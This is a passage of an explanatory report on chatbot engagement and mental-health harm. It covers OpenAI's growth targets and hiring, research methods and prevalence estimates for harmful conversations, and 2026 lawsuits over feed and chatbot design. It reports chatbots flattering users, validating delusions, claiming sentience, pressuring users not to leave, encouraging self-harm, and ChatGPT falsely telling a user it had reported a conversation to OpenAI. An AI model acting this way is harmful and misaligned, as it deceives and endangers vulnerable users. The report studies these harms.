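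OpenAI could have met that goal in different ways. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users opened it on an average of three days a week (an invented figure), about 343 million people used it on a typical day, and OpenAI needed 17 million more. It could attract 40 million new weekly users with the same habits, or get existing users to come on one extra day every seven weeks or so. A more useful product could do either. Flattery or more notifications might also get existing users to come more often, and the daily count would be the same whatever the cause.

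According to *Фіджі Сімо залишає посаду №2 в OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026), ChatGPT's growth slowed late that year and OpenAI missed internal revenue targets. The company responded partly by putting more effort into coding tools, where it trailed Anthropic.

### Who moved

These are four of the people most closely involved in ChatGPT's growth:

| Person | Earlier career | Role at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Turley | Dropbox and Instacart | Joined in 2022; became head of ChatGPT |
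| Kevin Weil | Executive at Meta | Chief product officer from 2024; left in April 2026 |
| Fidji Simo | Over a decade at Meta, where she rose to head of Facebook, then chief executive of Instacart | Ran the applications business from 2025; now a part-time adviser |
| Vijaye Raji | A decade at Meta, then founder of Statsig | Named technology chief for applications in September 2025 |

Simo was the most senior of them. She joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and in May 2025 the company hired her to head a new Applications division, as Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role*. At her first all-hands meeting, she acknowledged that she and many others there had come from Meta and said she wanted to do things differently at OpenAI.

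Fidji Simo went on medical leave in April 2026 and announced in July that she would not return full time. She had overseen more than half of OpenAI's workforce, according to Hinchliffe's *Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, took over the ChatGPT product business, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). Other duties went to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Sarah Friar, the finance chief.

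The best-known estimate for the wider staff comes from The Information, which found about 630 OpenAI employees on LinkedIn who had previously worked for Meta, or roughly 20% of some 3,000 employees. OpenAI's Slack had a channel for them. An earlier, undated analysis, Punks and Pinstripes' *OPEN AI Is Big Tech's Entrepreneur Exodus*, found that 34 of 736 OpenAI employees, or about 5%, had come from Meta and 59 from Google.

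The rise from 5% to 20% may partly reflect different counting methods. The Information seems to have counted anyone who had ever worked at Meta, while the earlier analysis may have counted only people who came straight from there. Simo, who arrived from Instacart, would be in The Information's count but perhaps not in the earlier one. Google is also a larger source than Meta. It supplied about a quarter of OpenAI's hires, according to Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*, and nearly half of OpenAI's hires in the past three years came from Google, Meta, Apple or Microsoft.

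Neither count measures how many of these people had worked on growth. Meta has about 75,000 employees, including AI researchers, data center engineers and recruiters who may never have worked on a feed. The Information also points out that few people have run products on the scale of Facebook or Instagram, so a company with hundreds of millions of users would find it hard to avoid hiring some of them.

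In early 2025, an employee-led task force at OpenAI circulated a survey about whether the company's culture was becoming too much like Meta's, and later widened its scope to big tech in general. The survey shows that staff were worried, but not whether the culture had changed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company hires for "diverse perspectives" and welcomes open debate.

### Companies that run both feeds and chatbots

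Meta, Google and xAI each run both a social platform and a chatbot, so growth methods can reach the chatbot without anyone changing employers. Meta already tests new versions of its AI characters for how much people use them. Google runs both YouTube and Gemini. At xAI, which took over X in 2025, technology has also moved in the other direction, from the Grok-1 model to X's feed.

Staff also move in both directions between social media and AI companies. Luke Metz, a prominent researcher, left OpenAI for Meta in August 2026 (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

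The products have also become more alike. In September 2025, Meta added Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, to its chatbot app. Days later, OpenAI released Sora, a video app that is also a social network. Some OpenAI employees doubted that the company was ready to moderate a social network. Sam Altman told them that people would still want lighthearted content in a world with superintelligence. Meta had been making a similar argument to researchers it hoped to recruit. Former Meta staff may have influenced Sora, but two companies competing for the same users could have built similar apps without them.

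### Reasons to doubt that former Meta staff are the main cause

Social media companies also trained many of the people who try to limit the damage. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's early content rules, led trust and safety at OpenAI until 2023. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela worked on responsible AI at Facebook and later became OpenAI's head of recruiting. Raji's job at OpenAI included product engineering and "Integrity", the usual name at Meta for work against abuse.

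How much such people can do depends on their authority. Johannes Heidecke, who led the effort to make ChatGPT safer for vulnerable users, left OpenAI in July 2026 as the company merged its safety and research groups, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

A background in social media evidently doesn't determine what someone will do with a chatbot. Some veterans of social media, such as Arturo Béjar and Frances Haugen, are among its harshest critics. Instagram co-founder Kevin Systrom has accused AI companies of chasing engagement. His co-founder, Mike Krieger, became chief product officer at Anthropic in 2024, less than two years before the company ruled out ads in Claude.

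People don't need a background in social media to build a chatbot that is hard to leave. Noam Shazeer was an AI researcher at Google for many years before he led the companion app Character.AI (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*). Character.AI was one of the apps whose characters pressured users not to leave in the tests by De Freitas and colleagues, though Shazeer had returned to Google by then.

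OpenAI staff had also considered the problem before most of the Meta veterans arrived. In 2020, when the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, they debated emotional manipulation and users' dependence on chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher there, thought Replika's use was risky. She later said some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. By late 2025, it planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. It had since gained a huge consumer business and thousands of new employees, either of which could explain the change.

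### Separating people from business conditions

OpenAI's growth targets and its hiring from Meta may have a common cause. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in 2025, and to justify that figure it had to increase users and revenue. A company in that position sets ambitious targets and recruits people who have met such targets before. It would end up with goals like Meta's and staff from Meta even if those staff had no say in the goals.

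OpenAI's recruitment seems to follow its strategy. As it pursued business customers in 2026, it hired senior people from ServiceNow, Google Cloud and Slack, according to *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026). When it sped up its advertising business, it hired from Meta, as The Information reported in *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*.

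The dates also count against blaming Simo or Raji much. OpenAI began tracking usage under Turley, who had worked at Dropbox and Instacart, neither a social media company. A leaked strategy paper from January 2025 described ChatGPT as a "super assistant" that would compete with human interaction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. OpenAI hired Simo four months later, and she and Raji both arrived after the release of HH. But Weil was already chief product officer, so the dates don't rule out influence from Meta.

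OpenAI's annualized ad revenue tripled between the end of August and early December 2026, after Simo had left and with Brockman in charge. By August he ran almost the whole commercial side of the company, as Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*. The growth is weak evidence that business conditions mattered more to OpenAI's advertising than Simo did, because OpenAI had launched the ads while she was running the business and the people who sold them stayed on. Altman never worked at Meta either, yet in October 2025 he praised Instagram's ads as useful to him.

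The dispute between Weil and Murati is the best sign that individual people matter. They worked for the same company, with the same investors and product, but had different goals. Business pressure may explain why the company wanted growth, but they could still disagree about whether a rising user count was success in itself.

OpenAI's records of release decisions would be more informative than any of this. Suppose an auditor found 40 cases in which an A/B test favored a version that staff had doubts about, and managers from social media companies had decided 20 of them. If those managers had released 16 of their 20 versions and other managers had released 9 of theirs, background would seem to matter. If both groups had released about 16, pressure on the whole company would be the better explanation. The auditor would have to check which products each group ran, because a company is likely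 to put its growth specialists in charge of the products it most wants to grow. Comparing decisions about one product before and after a change of manager would reduce that problem, provided the company's targets had not also changed.

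## Who can see the harm when conversations are private

An auditor comparing OpenAI's release decisions would also want to know which versions of ChatGPT had hurt people, but outsiders can rarely find that out. Much of what the public knows about social media feeds came from people who, without the companies' help, could read the posts and record what the software showed to different users. Chatbot replies are harder to study this way because each one normally appears only on one person's screen.

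### How outsiders studied feeds

The simplest method was to read public posts and count reactions. CrowdTangle, a tool that Facebook bought in 2016 and offered to journalists and researchers, showed which public posts got the most likes, comments and shares. It did not show how many people had seen a post. Meta shut it down in August 2024.

Other investigators opened test accounts. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal ran automated TikTok accounts with assigned interests. When one lingered on sad videos, TikTok soon filled its feed with more of them. Browser extensions recorded what real users saw. Leaks exposed internal research that outsiders could not have produced, such as the memos about Facebook's 2018 ranking change.

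A researcher can use a browser extension to measure amplification, which is how much more often the ranking shows some kind of post than a neutral order would. Suppose 500 volunteers install an extension that saves the first ten posts in their ranked feed and the ten newest posts from accounts they follow, for 5,000 posts in each set. If 1,200 of the ranked posts and 800 of the newest ones are angry, the ranking amplifies anger by 50%. Both sets come from the same people at the same moment, so differences between the people using each feed can't explain the result.

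Milli and colleagues used this method, with a Chrome extension, to audit Twitter. Twitter had no role in the study, and the researchers published their data and code so that others could check the results.

### Why these methods mostly fail for chatbots

Chatbot conversations leave no public posts to count. The public sees only what users decide to share, such as examples of ChatGPT's absurd flattery in April 2025.

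Testers can ask a chatbot any question from a new account, but that account won't have months of earlier conversation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI has acknowledged its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Short tests may therefore miss the worst replies.

A browser extension could copy a user's chats, but researchers would have no equivalent of a chronological feed to compare the replies with. They could ask another model to answer the same message. However, the user might have responded differently to that answer, which would have changed the rest of the conversation.

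Companion apps are harder still to study. *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, a 2026 study of role play on Character.AI, notes that the app, unlike Reddit, has no data service for researchers. The study relied on Reddit posts and a list of pages from Character.AI's website. The company has since discontinued the list, which left out some popular chatbots, including ones that impersonate real people.

Even people close to a user may not know what the user is telling a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reported that Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts before her death but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and at first they blamed her job search.

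### Conversations that users donate

Researchers can ask users for their conversations. ChatGPT lets people download their history, and European law gives them a right to the data a company holds about them. The 300 people in the study by Karnam and colleagues used that right. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), the donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan uploaded their conversations after a script on each participant's own computer removed names, email addresses and other personal details.

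Donated chat histories can show how someone's use changes over months or years. But both groups of researchers recruited people through websites that pay for small online jobs, and only those willing to hand them over took part. People who are ashamed of a conversation, or too ill to fill in a survey, are unlikely to be included.

Public datasets save researchers from recruiting donors. WildChat, for example, gave people free access to a chatbot in return for permission to publish their conversations. But such datasets contain few long or private exchanges. Karnam and colleagues found that conversations in their donated collection spanned 16.6 hours on average, presumably with long breaks, compared with less than half an hour in the other datasets they examined.

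A donated sample can also shrink substantially during screening. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI. It kept 145 after excluding role play unconnected with the user's real identity and chats too short to analyze. The 47 from Replika averaged 564 turns, but their median was 30, so a few long conversations could dominate any count of messages.

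### Transcripts of delusional episodes

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They found participants through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group, and collected logs from 19 people, containing 391,562 messages. One of the 19 had died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot. The researchers read the logs, drew up 28 categories of behavior and had a language model label every message.

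Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages had a marker of sycophancy, but the researchers' markers included summarizing what the user had just said, which a good listener might also do.

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%.

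In the study, conversations also continued more than twice as long on average after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. A company that rewarded long conversations could therefore unintentionally reward romance. But the result doesn't show that romance kept people talking, because users who were already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to turn romantic.

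These percentages do not apply to chatbot users in general. Everyone in the study reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. They also had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so the study can't show whether chatbots flattered such users any less. The labeling software also made errors, agreeing with the majority of human reviewers on only 77.9% of a test sample. The study is most useful for showing what chatbots wrote as these episodes developed, which a later survey could not reconstruct.

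### Journalists and courts

Journalists can check what happened offline. Some of Moore and colleagues' participants came through reporters who had already confirmed the events described in the logs. In what is still the best-known press count, Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 crises among ChatGPT users, including nine hospitalizations and three deaths.

A single well-documented case can reveal a fault that counting cases would not. Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks convinced that he had made a major mathematical discovery. According to Fortune (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the full transcript and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI. Brooks therefore had reason to think OpenAI knew about the problem, though the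 company may never have seen it.

The true number of crises must be higher than 50, but nobody can tell from press reports how much higher. Reporters mostly hear from people who recovered enough to talk or whose relatives came forward. The cases they find may also exaggerate some patterns. The Wall Street Journal's reporting found that longer conversations made delusions more likely, according to Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*. That may be right, but reporters who look for people in crisis will meet many heavy users even if conversation length has no effect.

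Lawsuits have made other conversations public. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in April 2025, filed a complaint that describes thousands of chats. According to the AI Incident Database, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and by late fall was asking it about his mental health. Covering another case, 404 Media quotes ChatGPT telling a man grieving a breakup, "Keep coming back here when you need."

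A complaint contains the passages that best support one side. Courts can also order discovery, which requires each side to give the other relevant documents and can expose what a company knew. Discovery revealed Meta's Project Mercury, but not until five years after the study.

### Simulated users

Researchers can't put people through a crisis to see how a chatbot responds. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) instead created simulated users based on donated histories and introduced suicidal thoughts, self-harm and anxiety into the invented conversations. Researchers can repeat such a test on every new model.

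A simulation shows what a chatbot would write to a certain kind of person, but not how many such people there are or how the reply would affect them. A simulated user may also be easier or harder to talk out of a delusion than a real one.

All these methods leave it uncertain how often harm occurs. A review published in August 2026 examined 119 papers and listed 22 types of mental health harm from chatbots, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026). The review concluded that researchers still don't know how often problems such as sycophancy occur or how they affect users.

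### When OpenAI began to look

Only the companies can count signs of harm across all their users, and in early 2025 OpenAI was not doing so. Its investigations team searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. One of the first warnings came in March, when Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from users. Some wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe.

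OpenAI also had evidence from its joint research with MIT, published that month, which found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users. Safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorously designed, and that the suggestion made no progress for months. The study had weaknesses, but a break reminder takes little effort to add, and the finding was also a good reason to start searching conversations for distress.

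OpenAI published its first estimates in October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The third column assumes 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

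The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure, because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation, asking outside clinicians to review the guides, and using an automated system to flag matching conversations. The system has to allow some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases. Because the problems are so rare, even a small error rate can change the estimates substantially.

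Suppose 400,000 of the 800 million users really showed signs of psychosis or mania. A system that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else would flag about 560,000 people, of whom 320,000 would be real cases and about 240,000 would be false alarms. A system that raised no false alarms but caught only half of the real cases would flag the same number if 1.12 million users really showed signs. These error rates are invented. OpenAI did not publish its own with the estimates, though it warned that the estimates "may change materially".

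The categories also overlap. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* reported that roughly three million users showed signs of serious problems, which is about the sum of the three rows. That sum counts anyone who showed two kinds of signs twice, so the real total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to just under three million. These are all weekly figures, and the total over a year would be much higher if different people showed signs each week than if the same people did throughout.

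Some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Most of these potentially vulnerable people, though, may never have a harmful conversation with a chatbot.

OpenAI also reported that its October model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that did not meet the company's guidelines. Clinicians judging such replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so a different panel might have found a larger or smaller improvement.

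### Anthropic's automated studies

*Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. It covered 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using a method designed so that people would not have to read them. A small model first discarded irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest for severity and wrote short descriptions of them. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarized each group without long quotations.

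About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs because Claude had confirmed a delusion or invented information. About one in 300 came from a severely vulnerable user. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Anthropic's 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% measure different things, so they can't show which chatbot is safer. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness, whatever ChatGPT wrote back, while Anthropic counted conversations in which its chatbot's replies were the problem.

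The researchers also looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief or acted on one, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with such signs received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Users evidently did not recognize these conversations as harmful, so a company that relied on complaints would miss them. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values received below-average ratings, often because the users had come back to express regret.

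The method examined each conversation separately, so it would miss a belief that built up over several weeks of short chats. It also missed anyone who regretted following Claude's advice but didn't say so in the same conversation. The researchers report that more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could rate a chat severe when a person called it moderate and still be within one level. Outsiders can reuse the published instructions on other data, but they can't repeat the study on Claude's conversations without Anthropic's help.

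### What more access would cost

People already read some private chats. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that under a ruling by Europe's top court, the company that collects such data has to tell users.

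OpenAI also reviews chats for safety. The company says it investigates the most serious cases in depth and notifies the police of imminent and credible threats to other people. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the team reading disturbing messages is tiny and cannot keep up. Because people at OpenAI already read some chats, keeping independent researchers out protects users' privacy less than it might seem to.

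Wider access would still carry risks. *Remembering Is Not Enough* warns that a long history can identify someone even without names, and that a simulated user based on it may be recognizable too. A friend of the man who couldn't sleep would recognize him from the recent move, the canceled visit and the four-hour drive. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used the donated histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to study how chat logs and stored memories put people's health privacy at risk. People who expect strangers to read their chats may also stop confiding in a chatbot, including some who have nobody else to tell.

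Moore and colleagues did not release their participants' full logs. They propose that companies share anonymized reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers through secure repositories, and publish their safety research regardless of the results.

Checking OpenAI's estimates would require reading fairly few conversations. In a random sample of one million users, a system that flagged 0.07% would flag about 700, give or take about 50. If independent clinicians then read 500 of the flagged cases under strict confidentiality, they could estimate the share of false alarms to within about four percentage points. Finding the cases the system missed would intrude on far more people's privacy. In the example above, the system missed 80,000 people, so reviewers would have to read the chats of about 10,000 unflagged users to find one of them. Reviewing flagged cases seems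 worth the loss of privacy, especially if users can opt out. Simulated conversations and donated chat histories are a better place to start looking for missed cases.

### What the complete record makes possible

Chatbot companies have an advantage over social media companies in studying harm because their records often contain users' distress in their own words, along with the chatbot's exact reply. A feed's records show what a user saw and clicked but seldom how it made the user feel, which is why Instagram had to survey teenagers. Chatbot companies can also search across many messages for risks that no single message reveals, as OpenAI has begun to do for self-harm and harm to others.

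Anthropic's record of conversations has gaps. It keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so its researchers had to use only chats that users had rated to study changes over a year. When a user stops writing, the company can't tell whether they have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died.

Even so, a company could combine these records with its A/B tests to find out whether a new version causes distress. Suppose OpenAI had tested HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, on a million users and kept another million on the old one. If its system flagged 800 people in the first group for signs of psychosis or mania and 700 in the second, the difference would be more than two and a half times the standard error. The system's errors would matter less in this comparison because it would make roughly the same ones in both groups. OpenAI would still have to allow for how much people wrote,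 since a version that keeps users talking gives them more chances to reveal distress they already had.

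## What court rulings on feeds mean for chatbots

Until recently, U.S. lawsuits blaming social media companies for harm rarely reached a jury. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. In 2026, plaintiffs won two jury verdicts by challenging the companies' own conduct and designs instead of users' posts. Lawyers are now bringing similar claims against chatbot companies.

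### Suing over the design

Suppose a 13-year-old girl develops an eating disorder after months of watching diet videos on Instagram. Section 230 would probably block a lawsuit by her parents over the videos, because other users made them. But her parents could argue that Instagram kept her watching until three in the morning with endless scrolling and notifications, which Meta designed itself. On this theory, an app is a product, and its maker can be liable for a dangerous design, just like the maker of a faulty heater. This was the core argument against Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles, according to Axios' *Meta and YouTube found negligent in landmark social media addiction trial*.

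The companies can reply that a design does harm only through the posts it delivers, since people keep scrolling to see the posts. Ranking is especially hard to classify because newspaper editors also choose what people see first. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about it. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), one held that Section 230 covered Facebook's recommendations, but in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's because they were TikTok's own speech.

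The judges in the main 2026 cases let the design claims proceed. In California state court, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to end one plaintiff's case before trial, as Tech Policy Press' *Social media giants on trial in California as courts revisit tech immunity* reported. In a federal case brought by dozens of states, Meta failed to get the claims thrown out in 2024 and again in June 2026. A court dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal that August, according to the California Attorney General (2026).

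### The verdicts and settlements of 2026

Individuals, school districts and states have all sued. Courts handle large groups of similar claims partly through bellwether trials, which are early trials of single cases that help both sides judge what the rest are worth. These were the main events of 2026:

| Date | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 24 | New Mexico against Meta | Jury decides on $375 million in penalties |
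| March 25 | First Los Angeles bellwether, against Meta and YouTube | Jury awards $6 million |
| May | First federal school district bellwether | Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settle |
| June 9 | First Los Angeles bellwether | Judge refuses to overturn the verdict |
| July | First Los Angeles bellwether | Meta and Google appeal |
| Early August | New Mexico against Meta, second phase | Judge orders Meta to pay $567 million more |
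| August 26 | Dozens of states against Meta | Meta settles in the second week of trial |
| October 30 and November 2 | Second Los Angeles bellwether | Meta settles, then Snap |

New Mexico argued that Meta knew its platforms were damaging children's mental health and hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation on them. The jury found thousands of violations, each counted separately toward the penalty, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). Because the penalty punished Meta's conduct, the state did not have to prove how ill any particular child had become.

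The Los Angeles case had a single plaintiff, identified in court papers as K.G.M. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at around nine, and said that addiction to them had led to depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the verdict. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Jurors split 10 to 2, and a civil verdict in California needs only nine of 12. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, leaving the companies with their appeals (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*; MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026).

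The second Los Angeles case ended without a verdict, so it didn't show whether another jury would agree. Two teenagers blamed the companies' designs for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders, and CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction* (2026) mentions endless scrolling among the features they complained of. TikTok and YouTube had already settled. Meta settled during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Snap settled three days later, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). The next federal school district trial, involving Tucson, is due in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group.

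### What Meta agreed to change

Reports of the August settlement give different totals because Texas made its own agreement. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 other states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The two remaining states are New Mexico, which had already won its own case, and Florida, whose attorney general thought the terms too weak. Meta denies wrongdoing.

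The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms for users under 18, which include:

- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours, unless the default is changed
- no counts of likes or reactions
- no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
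- the option of a feed that is not personalized

The two-hour limit covers Facebook and Instagram together and is stricter than the New Mexico judge's limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. But neither limit changes what the ranking software optimizes for. Under the settlement, teenagers get the personalized feed unless they opt out, and endless scrolling remains.

A teenager who reaches the limit can also open TikTok, just as adults who were paid to leave Instagram switched to other apps. The settlement partly addresses this. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, explain that $12 billion is guaranteed and roughly $5 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap coming under similar obligations. If they do, Meta's daily limit for teenagers drops to one hour. Meta publicly urged YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same measures, even though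 it would then owe more. It presumably did so because it stands to lose users to any rival without a limit.

The payments are spread over ten years. The main settlement would cost Meta $1.7 billion a year, about 1% of its 2024 advertising revenue, so the restrictions on use could matter more to the company than the money.

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, data and internal documents, and can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. Meta must plan a correction for any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are not otherwise binding. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents and outside researchers would learn little from them.

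Accounts differ on when the terms took effect. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reported that the court entered the judgment on August 26, but a Fortune article published two days later (2026) said the judge still had to approve it.

### What a verdict or a settlement proves

A civil jury decides whether a claim is more likely true than not. Jurors who were 60% sure that K.G.M.'s compulsive use had contributed to her depression had to side with her on that point, whereas a scientist with the same confidence would want another study. The jurors also judged only one person's case. They could have been right about a girl who started on YouTube at six even if social media barely affects the average user, or wrong about her even if it harms many other teenagers. The verdict therefore can't settle the scientific dispute about teenagers, and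 it doesn't separate the effect of engagement ranking from the effects of notifications or other people's photographs.

Settlements prove even less, because a company can settle while believing that it would probably win. The states suing Meta had argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Fortune. Even if Meta saw only a 6% chance of losing $200 billion, its expected loss would have been $12 billion, which is the guaranteed part of what it agreed to pay.

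A jury's verdict does not bind other courts, so the Los Angeles verdict is not precedent, although Axios described it that way. A published decision on the July appeals would have more legal force because it could determine which design claims California's trial courts must allow to proceed. The verdict does show that jurors may accept the design argument once they hear it, which makes similar claims more expensive for companies to fight.

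### Section 230 and replies that a company generates

Section 230 protects a company from liability for information that someone else provided. OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's replies, so this protection fits them poorly. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the defense as highly unlikely to succeed. According to the case tracker swspeech.pages.dev, Microsoft did not raise it in *Battle v. Microsoft*, a case about an AI system mixing up people's identities.

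Some cases are less clear. A chatbot that quotes a website word for word is passing on someone else's information. On Character.AI, users write the descriptions of many characters, so the company could argue that part of a character's behavior comes from users. But the model still composes the replies, and the law can treat a company as a provider of information it helped create.

Because Section 230 is a weak defense for chatbot companies, free speech becomes a more important one. If a chatbot's words belong to the company and not to its users, the company can argue that the First Amendment protects those words. Plaintiffs who sue over chatbots therefore have to use the design theory to separate the product from the company's own words, rather than from other people's posts as in the feed cases. This is harder because a chatbot's flattery reaches the user only as words.

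The man whose friend canceled a visit could sue over the chatbot's sentence calling the friendship one-sided, but that case would be about speech. If he instead claimed that the company, despite warnings from its staff, chose a more flattering version of the chatbot because it brought people back, the case would be about a business decision. A judge might still ask how that decision hurt him other than through the sentence.

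In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product because the complaint focused on specific design features. She allowed Character.AI to invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

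This was a significant but limited early win for plaintiffs. It was a trial judge's preliminary ruling, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026, before a jury or appeals court could consider it.

### The suits against OpenAI

The case Adam Raine's parents brought in August 2025 is still pending. It is one of 12 lawsuits that a judge ordered on February 3 to proceed together as the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Lawyers from the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm known for suing social media companies, helped request the order. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts, and they attack what they call its "sycophantic design."

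The consolidated ChatGPT cases are less about children than the cases against Meta. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law blog, describes eight of them. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and only two of the eight involve minors. A settlement like Meta's, which restricts use only for people under 18, would not have covered the adults in the other six.

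OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", not a product. If a court agreed, plaintiffs could lose their product liability claims, though they might still sue for negligence. AI companies may also argue that they can't trace a harmful reply to any particular piece of programming, which makes it hard to say what a safer design would have been.

That argument seems weaker for sycophancy than for a single strange reply. Engineers can find a safer design by comparing whole versions of a model, without having to explain each sentence. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o within days of releasing the flattering one, known as HH, so a less flattering alternative was available. But HH can't explain every case, since Adam Raine died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before its release.

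Plaintiffs also have to show that the chatbot contributed to the harm. They have better evidence than people who sue over feeds in one respect, because the transcript preserves each reply. But someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is already in distress, and the transcript can't show what would have happened with a better reply. OpenAI has raised a related defense in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Causation is harder to prove in that suit than in a case about what ChatGPT told a user about himself, because the gunman chose to attack other people. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow is also contesting the company's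 free-speech defense.

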